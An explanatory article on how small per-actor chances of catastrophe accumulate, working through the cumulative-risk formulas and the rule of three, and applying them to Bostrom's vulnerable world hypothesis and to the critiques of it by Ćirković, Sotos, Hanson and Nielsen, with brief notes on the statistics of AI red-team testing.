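# How small chances of catastrophe add up across many actors and repeated attempts

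## How small chances add up

Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one of many separate opportunities for disaster ends in disaster. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, traces the theory behind it to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurance companies, which needed it to set profitable rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same arithmetic to civilization, arguing that if a technology enabled very many people to cause mass destruction, devastation would be close to certain in a world governed as ours is. Some critics reply that the danger could fall faster than it accumulates, and others that defenders would multiply along with attackers. They all use short formulas, most of which need only school algebra.

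### At least one in n draws

In this section, a draw is a single opportunity for catastrophe, such as one actor in one year, one attempted attack, or one run of an AI system. The chance that a draw ends in catastrophe is p, and the number of draws is n.

The easiest route is to work out the chance that nothing happens. One draw passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, the chances multiply. Two draws both pass harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^2, and n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability, the chance that at least one draw ends in catastrophe, is whatever remains:

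1 − (1 − p)^n

Engineers use the same calculation for machines. In an example from NIST, a computer needs two working microprocessors, so its chance of surviving is the square of one processor's chance.

When np is small, the chance of at least one catastrophe is very nearly np. Adding up the n chances counts outcomes with two or more catastrophes more than once, but these outcomes are rare when np is small. The sum is therefore never too low, and it is too high by at most half of (np)^2. When np is 0.1, the sum is 10% and the exact figure is 9.5%.

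For larger values the sum turns into nonsense: three million draws at one in a million each would make a "probability" of 300%. A better approximation uses the natural logarithm, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, relies on this step to model how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can end it, and shows how little it costs: for p = 0.001 the logarithm is −0.0010005. It follows that (1 − p)^n is about e^(−np), and the cumulative probability about

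1 − e^(−np)

Here p must be small, but np can be any size. Suppose each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year.

| Actors | np | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

Up to about 100,000 actors the risk grows in step with their number. After that it flattens, because a probability cannot pass 100%.

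Adding years has the same effect as adding actors. Over t years, n actors make nt draws, which Sotos measures in "entity-years", and only the product of actors, years and chance matters. A single actor with a 1% chance each year has a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 years. A million actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, reach the same figure in one year.

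If actors' chances differ but are all small, the exponent is the sum of the individual chances. This approximation fails when someone's chance is large, and Sotos considers the extreme case of a person who acquires the means specifically to use them. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, the cumulative probability is 63%, but it rises to 100% if one person is certain to cause a catastrophe and the others have no chance of doing so, even though the average chance is the same.

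The formula also gives the time needed to reach a given probability. Setting e^(−npt) equal to one half gives a median wait of about 0.7/(np) years, where n is now the number of actors and p is each actor's chance per year. For a million actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year, Sotos gets a median of about 700 years. The risk becomes substantial well before the median. The cumulative probability reaches 5% at about one-thirteenth of the median and 1% at about one-seventieth, which here is ten years.

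### How many catastrophes, and whether there is one

The product np is the expected number of catastrophes, which is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same n draws. People who test AI systems often want this number. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect from a language model in service by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability per query.

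When n is large and np = 1, the expected number of catastrophes is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. For a chatbot that occasionally gives a harmful answer, the count matters because the operator can fix the fault and carry on. An event that ends civilization can happen only once. NIST likewise uses "repair rate" for systems that engineers can repair and reserves "hazard rate" for things that fail once and for all.

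Counting expected deaths instead of expected events can give a very different impression of a risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the safety case for the RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people had worried that it might create a hypothetical form of matter able to consume the Earth. The physicists Dar and colleagues had used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below two in a hundred million. Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorized an experiment certain to kill 120 people. On the usual principle that societies are averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same.

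### The hazard rate and survival

So far we have assumed that the danger per year is constant. If it varies, we can describe it with the hazard rate h(t), which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may be different the next.

Let S(t) be the survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. During a very short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the remaining survival probability disappears:

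S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt)

This is the earlier multiplication again, with one factor for each short interval and a p that may change from one to the next. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since ln(1 − h(t)dt) is about −h(t)dt, the logarithm of S(t) is minus the total of all those small amounts. Call that total H(t), the accumulated hazard, or in calculus terms the integral of h from 0 to t. Then

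S(t) = e^(−H(t))

which is also how IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' association, relates the two. With n actors and a constant small p, the hazard rate is np, the accumulated hazard is npt, and the earlier formula comes back.

Over a century, a hazard of 1% a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. If the hazard is 1% a year for fifty years and 0.1% a year for the next fifty, the total is only 0.55 and the chance of survival is 58%. One of the replies to Bostrom depends on whether real dangers fall in this way, and fast enough. Dangers can also rise, and in Sotos's model the median survival time drops from 600 years to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1% a year.

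### The rule of three

These calculations take p as given, but p is hard to estimate for an event that nobody has yet seen. A record without failures can still put an upper bound on it. Suppose that N independent trials produce no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N. Setting that equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound because, at any higher rate, N trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

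In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations on more than 30 patients without a complication.

If a product passes 1,000 tests without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3% per use. At that rate, a million uses would be expected to bring about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower. But even if it were a thousand times lower, at three in a million, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one failure in a million uses, and the 1,000 tests would almost always miss the problem. A tester would need 300 million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound enough that a million uses carry only a 1% chance of any failure.

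Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests in which AI developers try to provoke harmful answers. If a model produces harm in 1% of responses, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful response, and wrongly passing the model, below 5%. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts, but a model that produces harm once in 1,000 responses would still pass all of them about 59% of the time. Kaur also compares that model with one that produces harm half as often. A clean result barely distinguishes the two, because it is 0.77 times as probable for the worse model as for the better one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

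Running more test prompts adds evidence of safety only slowly, but using better prompts can add much more. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for a testing campaign that elicits harm from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from a safe one only one time in ten. If one such campaign elicits no harm, that is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from a fixed list aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm.

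An upper bound on a risk can be far higher than the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and nobody had reason to think the new one was twelve times worse. Starting from the old agent's record and updating on the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues put the next patient's risk at 0.022%. They acknowledge that this result depends on the starting assumption. Even among starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

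Treating the bound as an estimate can overstate a risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that regulators' use of the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The opposite mistake is to take a small bound as proof of safety without adding it up over repeated runs. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the risk per run equalled their bound of two in a hundred million, np would be 1 and the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. Kent stresses that the true risk might well be zero, but he suggests judging any bound by asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk were known to equal it.

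### What the formulas assume

The simple version of the calculation, with one fixed p and n draws, rests on four assumptions:

- The draws are independent.
- The rate is known, so that the calculation starts from one definite p and not from a range of guesses.
- The rate is constant. It does not change from year to year, nor, where the evidence comes from tests, between the tests and actual use.
- One success is enough. The first catastrophe ends the count, and nothing short of it matters.

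Sotos builds all four assumptions into his basic model. The last one allows for failed attempts, as long as p accounts for them. If an actor makes at most one attempt a year, p is the chance of an attempt multiplied by s, the attack success rate, which is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences and causes the catastrophe. An actor with a one-in-10,000 chance of trying and a one-in-100 chance of succeeding if it tries has a p of one in a million.

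Studies also differ in how severe an outcome must be to count as a "catastrophe", so their numbers cannot be compared directly. NIST lets the engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure, and the choice can matter even for a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses three definitions: the first counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

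The gap is much wider for civilizations. Kent is concerned with the destruction of the planet, while Sotos considers a civilization ended when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which might take far fewer deaths. Sotos also describes an earlier model by Cooper, who defined extinction as a population below 4,000. Cooper imagined ten billion people, increasing by 2% a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half of everyone. At first there would be 1,000 releases a year, or about one every nine hours. Yet the average time to extinction was 8,000 years, because each release also halves the number of people who might make the next one, and the survivors multiply. If the catastrophe were instead the death of half of humanity, the average wait would be about nine hours with the same p.

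## The argument that wide access makes catastrophe nearly certain

The formulas give a large cumulative probability only when np is large. Anyone who thinks civilization is in danger therefore needs a reason to expect many capable actors, or a chance per actor that is not vanishingly small. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers reasons for both. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we haven't drawn one yet because of luck, not careful policy.

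### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

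Bostrom considers the possible responses and finds that they all fail. Szilard could ask his colleagues to keep quiet, but he could persuade them only by explaining the danger, which would spread the idea further. A government could ban nuclear physics, but doctoral students shut out of their field would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out, an opponent of the ban might publish the secret in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. Small chances already add up here, since the secret lasts only as long as everyone who knows it keeps it. Bostrom notes that when many actors each have some independent chance of taking a step alone, the probability that at least one takes it tends to one as their number grows. Even a very unwise step therefore becomes likely, although nearly everyone sees that it is unwise.

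Getting rid of the materials would be no easier, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no other group has ever had one.

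### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom's claim is that continued technological development will sooner or later give people capabilities that would almost certainly bring devastation, unless the world first moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is the present world order, which he describes by three features:

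- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way of solving problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
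- Motives vary widely. Many actors care a good deal about their own money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting more than a decade. Today, 15% of the population is 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the present order would be dangerous enough to justify drastic measures to change it. He thinks even people highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much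 more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization might still avoid catastrophe by changing its default condition in time.

### Willing people and capable people

Easy atomic bombs would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. His other types mostly involve motives that ordinary people and governments share. A nuclear power may be tempted to strike first because it fears being struck, and billions of people may each pollute a little because it saves them money. A Type-1 vulnerability can lead to devastation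 through unusual motives alone, provided enough people can use the technology.

Bostrom says that the danger "almost follows from the law of large numbers". This is the theorem that when many independent people each have the same chance of doing something, the fraction who do it will be close to that chance. He also assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction. The motive might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness or curiosity about what would happen. He argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people would choose any given act, however immoral or self-defeating.

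Most of these people are harmless today because they lack the means to carry out such an act. The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to do it. Bostrom remarks that if only a handful of actors could launch a nuclear first strike, it would not be so alarming if one in a million of them would choose to. With nine nuclear states, np would be about one in 110,000. If eight billion people could each act, the same share would amount to 8,000 people. The number of able actors is not always easy to count. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the United States had delegated launch authority several rungs down the chain of command, and that still more officers were physically able to launch.

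Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to it, the total would nearly always be within 300 of 8,000. But this use of the law of large numbers depends on the assumed share, and Bostrom gives no data for his. The closest he comes to evidence is the example of malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

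### Many incidents or one

Bostrom illustrates the two forms of Type-1 vulnerability by varying his story. In "easy nukes", one person can destroy a city but not a civilization. Devastating a civilization would take hundreds of people who each destroy at least one city, but they would not need to know of one another or agree on anything.

In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, so one successful group anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. If that means a median of three years, the hazard rate is about 0.23 a year, or one successful group worldwide about every four years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons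 and would probably have used them.

If five people working for a year could produce only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, so Bostrom doubts that this would count as a civilizational vulnerability. A technology that does more damage per incident could count as one even if that damage were harder to cause.

The size of the residual affects the two forms very differently. Suppose that all eight billion people have the technology, that everyone willing to use it does so once and succeeds, and that destroying 300 cities would devastate civilization.

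| Share of people willing | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 99.97% | nearly 0% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 55% | nearly 0% |

When catastrophe requires many incidents, there is a sharp threshold. A share of one in ten million is fatal, while one in a hundred million is survivable, although it would still mean about 80 ruined cities. When one incident is enough, the chance of catastrophe is still about even at a share of one in ten billion. The argument is therefore far more robust in the single-incident case, provided that a technology that destructive is possible.

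The second form also leaves open what to count as a draw. If the work takes five people, each draw is a team, and the number of teams depends on whether willing people can find one another. Five people picked at random would almost never all belong to the residual, but Aum Shinrikyo's members were not picked at random. Organizations like it recruit, and they can persuade members to do things that few of them would have considered when they joined.

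### Why halving the danger may change little

If np is well above one, even a large reduction in the threat leaves the cumulative probability close to where it was. The following table starts from np = 10 over some fixed period.

| Reduction | np | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.995% |
| Half | 5 | 99.3% |
| Tenfold | 1 | 63% |
| Hundredfold | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Thousandfold | 0.01 | 1.0% |

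Persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would lower the risk by less than one percentage point. Lowering the risk to 1% would require making the group a thousand times smaller.

Halving np still helps. It doubles the expected wait, whatever the starting value, and here it raises the chance of survival from 0.005% to 0.7%, which is about 150 times higher but still poor. If np had started at 0.01, halving it would have halved the risk. How much partial measures help therefore depends on whether np is above or below one, and nobody has measured np for the technology in question because it does not exist.

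Reductions from separate measures also multiply. If one measure cuts the number of people with access tenfold, another cuts the share who want to act tenfold, and a third stops nine attempts in ten, together they give the thousandfold cut, although each alone would leave the risk at 63%. This works only if the measures fail independently, and they may not, because a group clever enough to get round the controls on materials may also be the most likely to escape the police.

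Bostrom himself estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons from uncertainty about how destructive a black-ball technology would be, rather than from a known np. Given an invention that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that such a person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 people if each killed one million, 120 if each killed ten million, 12 if each killed a hundred million, two if each killed a billion, and one if a single person could kill everyone.

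To see how this leads to a figure like his, suppose that the residual has 8,000 members, and that the number needed for devastation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. Reducing the residual to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. That range covers 0.3 of the 3.9 tenfold steps between 1 and 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8%. In all the other cases, the technology is so destructive that 4,000 people are enough.

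A modest cut would achieve little in either calculation, but a large one would achieve much more in the first. With np = 10 and one success enough for catastrophe, a hundredfold cut brings the risk below 10%. On Bostrom's assumptions, going from 8,000 people to 80 removes two of the 3.9 steps, and so only about half of the risk. In the remaining cases, a handful of people would be enough to cause catastrophe, and Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could reduce the residual to zero.

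He makes an exception for the early years of a technology. If only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it at first, n is small and the people are identifiable. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then make a real difference and allow time for other defences.

### Preventive policing

Bostrom considers several other countermeasures and finds most of them too weak to serve as general solutions. Stopping technological progress would be nearly impossible and itself catastrophic. Censorship only delays an idea, because others can rediscover it. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence cannot work on people who are willing to cause destruction even if they suffer greatly for it. He does favour developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, but this would not solve the problem if destruction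 had a permanent advantage over protection.

This leaves preventive policing, in which the state monitors everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can speak to the wearer or send a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

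Unlike efforts to change people's motives, policing can stop people whom nobody can persuade or deter, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that 8,000 people each make one attempt to release a pathogen that could end civilization. To keep the chance of even one success down to 1%, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000 on average. A force that stopped 99.9% of attempts would let about eight through, and civilization would almost certainly end. If the 8,000 attempts were made with easy atomic bombs instead, the same force would fail to save about eight cities, which would be horrifying but far below Bostrom's threshold.

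Bostrom therefore asks for "extremely high reliability", and in the pathogen case he requires it of every country. Even a well-governed state would leave the rest of the world exposed if it refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. This is why he pairs policing with global governance strong enough to overrule such a state.

He acknowledges that stronger policing and governance could do terrible harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival government left as an example of a better way. He says he offers no judgment on whether these measures would be good overall. The risk of a black ball is one reason for them, and other reasons may outweigh it.

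Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular danger appears, because the warning could be very short. A journal might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that this creates a "turnkey totalitarianism" that somebody else could switch on. For the nearer term, he recommends more modest steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials and equipment.

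### Shrinking the apocalyptic residual

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, agrees that the hypothesis deserves serious attention but wants to try other remedies before mass surveillance. One is a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers could use it to find out roughly where the black balls in Bostrom's urn are and avoid developing those technologies. Ćirković argues that Bostrom's metaphor makes invention look more random than it is, since every real technology develops from earlier ones through many steps that can be explained. He recognizes that a critic might think the task hopelessly complex, and in reply lists feats that experts once called impossible, such as flying from New York to Paris.

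His other remedy is to make the residual smaller. Bostrom mainly treats it as a fraction of humanity that will always exist. Ćirković compares it to the richest 1%, a group whose membership is always changing, and says the useful question is what turns someone into a member. He suggests that totalitarianism does so in a significant number of cases. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković therefore proposes limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people they have already affected.

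A novel can show how such a thing might happen, but not how often it does. Ćirković also cites scholars who describe a morbid streak in totalitarian ideology, but he does not estimate what share of would-be destroyers it has produced. His second example weakens the claim a little, because Ye's main ally in the novel is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity.

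His warning about surveillance does not depend on the size of that share. If intrusive policing drifts towards totalitarianism and that radicalizes more people, surveillance increases the number of attempts it has to stop. A system that intercepts nine attempts in ten would make things worse if it also made the residual more than ten times larger. Nobody knows whether the effect could be that strong, but the possibility means we cannot judge surveillance by its interception rate alone.

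Ćirković accepts that his programme might not reduce the residual risk to zero but says it would still delay catastrophe. This is consistent with the formulas, since halving the hazard rate doubles the expected wait. The delay is valuable if lasting protection, such as a vaccine or a better detector, is on its way, but otherwise it only postpones the same outcome.

The two philosophers disagree more sharply about how many people it takes to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks that with some technologies a single person anywhere would be enough. Ćirković thinks that even a Type-1 catastrophe probably requires some minimum number of people working together. If he is right, shrinking the residual lowers the risk much more than the table for np suggests. R willing people can form about R^5/120 different teams of five, so halving R divides the number of possible teams by about 32. This is the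 most favourable case, in which willing people meet by chance. If a single organization recruits them, the number of willing people in the world matters less.

### Two attempts to put numbers on it

Researchers studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilizations, have modeled the same argument. Sotos writes E for the number of people who hold a civilization-ending technology and P for the chance that each of them ends civilization in a given year. E and P mean the same as n and p, so the median lifetime of a civilization is again about 0.7/(EP) years.

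Sotos estimated E from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, where he found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers. He had no comparable source for P. The table shows the median lifetime in years for his count of authors and for one million people.

| P, per person per year | E = 180,000 | E = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 | 70 |
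| 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 | 700 |

Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology. If 180,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, a median of one century corresponds to each person having about a one in 26 million chance of causing it in a given year.

He also applies the model to civilizations on other worlds. Half of them are gone after one median lifetime, and half of the remainder after the next. After 80 such periods only one in 10^24 is left, which would explain why we see no others. If each period lasts 700 years, this takes about 55,000 years. The calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant throughout and that defences never catch up.

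Authorship is a questionable measure of who could cause a catastrophe. The figure of 180,000 is too high in that many people with five papers supplied the statistics, treated the patients or ran one instrument, and could not carry out a whole project alone. If the job takes a team, the number of capable teams could also be far smaller than the number of capable individuals. But the count leaves out technicians, students, and staff of companies and military laboratories who know how to do the work and never publish. It will also become less relevant if the work gets easier, since Type-1 vulnerabilities are those in which expertise stops being a barrier.

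If E is ten times too high, the true median is ten times longer, which moves us down one row in the table. The plausible values of P cover many more rows. The conclusion therefore depends less on E, which Sotos measured, than on P, which is how often we think a biologist would want to end civilization and succeed.

*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) had already proposed biotechnology as an answer to the puzzle. Cooper argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to reverse-engineer its genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In the simulation Sotos describes, the germs killed only about half the population each time, and extinction took 8,000 years on average.

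This long wait comes largely from the loss of potential attackers. It takes 22 halvings to bring ten billion people below Cooper's extinction threshold of 4,000. If there were still 1,000 releases a year regardless of how many people were left, 22 releases would take about eight days. In the model, though, attackers die along with everyone else. Once only about 290,000 people are left, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ, releases come only about once every 35 years. At 2% growth a year, the population doubles in the same time, so births make up for the deaths from each release.

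The average time to extinction depends on how much the death toll varies. If each release killed exactly half the population, extinction would require a run of releases in quick succession, each less likely than the one before because fewer people remained to cause it. By a rough calculation, the average wait would be millions of years or more. Suppose instead that a release is equally likely to kill any share of the population, from nobody to everybody, so that half is only the average. A population of N people suffers N/10^7 releases a year, and each has a 4,000/N chance of leaving fewer than 4,000 survivors. N cancels when these are multiplied, so the chance of extinction is one in 2,500 per year whatever the size of the population, and the average wait is 2,500 years.

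Cooper's 8,000 years lies between these extremes, which suggests that his germs varied in severity or that the model differed in another way. In either case, the loss of attackers explains the difference between days and millennia. Fewer attackers would give no protection against the pathogen Cooper feared, since nobody survives its first release. They also wouldn't help much by Bostrom's standard, under which one germ that kills half of humanity has devastated civilization.

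### Is the world like this?

These calculations show what would follow if a great many people could cause a catastrophe, but they are not evidence that so many people ever will be able to. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that Bostrom's paper appeared when many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft or computers. Hanson was sceptical, as he had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms.

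He later added two remarks in support. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Bostrom's paper, had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

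A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and pointed to the Soviet weapons left in eastern Europe after 1991. This is a fair point about cost, but it does not show an upward trend. A more basic problem is that a flat trend is better evidence against a gradual rise in danger than against a sudden discovery. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Anyone extrapolating from the explosives of 1933 would not have predicted this. The data do make it harder to claim that the world is already well on its way to a Type-1 vulnerability, but Bostrom does not claim that.

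Hanson's other objections concern policy. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that planning for very unlikely but extreme scenarios similarly makes bad policy. For every extreme story in which more governance saves the world, one can tell another in which it ruins the world, and he sees no good way to weigh them against each other. He also thinks Bostrom was too quick to pass over the drawbacks of strong governance as already well known, since a long view of the future should look for new drawbacks as well as new benefits. Bostrom partly anticipates this by declining to give an overall verdict. But an analysis that examines one side closely is likely to influence readers even if its author leaves the overall judgment to them.

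Most people take for granted what Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen offers it as a very rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, with a continuum of positions in between. Both could be true, because Nielsen's hypothesis concerns the end of civilization and Bostrom's only its devastation. A technology certain to kill a fifth of humanity, but unable to do worse, would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's.

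Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and has come to doubt it. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether "recipes for ruin" are possible: simple, cheap instructions for causing immense destruction that are almost impossible to control. To show how a civilization could be unaware of one, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating lie around like sand. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But once their chemists understood oxygen and sparks, anybody could start a fire that spread across the planet, because magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry.

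Nielsen also disputes the argument that no easy route to destruction exists because, if one did, it would already have come about by chance and nobody would be here. People have used this argument to rule out Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of them have ever occurred by chance. People who understand the science do not search at random, and they can go straight to the dangerous arrangements that billions of years of accidents have missed.

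The cost of weapons also offers little reassurance. Nielsen calculates that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars, excluding operations and costs after deployment. The same energy supplied as electricity would cost around $50,000. Such weapons stay out of private hands because the fissile material and the industry behind it are hard to obtain, and Nielsen sees no principle that guarantees a similar obstacle for every future weapon.

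He accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent. A cheap device that wiped out humanity would refute the friendly view, but even that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. People therefore have to judge how plausible the hypothesis is, and he thinks their judgments depend heavily on their training. A physicist has seen simple rules produce unexpected phenomena such as chain reactions, while an economist draws on different experience.

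Nielsen is more wary of surveillance as a remedy than Bostrom is. He finds it unclear whether any benefit would be worth living under Big Brother, and he suspects there are other solutions. If surveillance is necessary, he would like researchers to try to design a form with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plans and protect liberties at least as well as today's laws do. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and has not worked out how to build it. He is encouraged that past systems left much room for better safeguards against abuse, since most had weak outside oversight and rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives.

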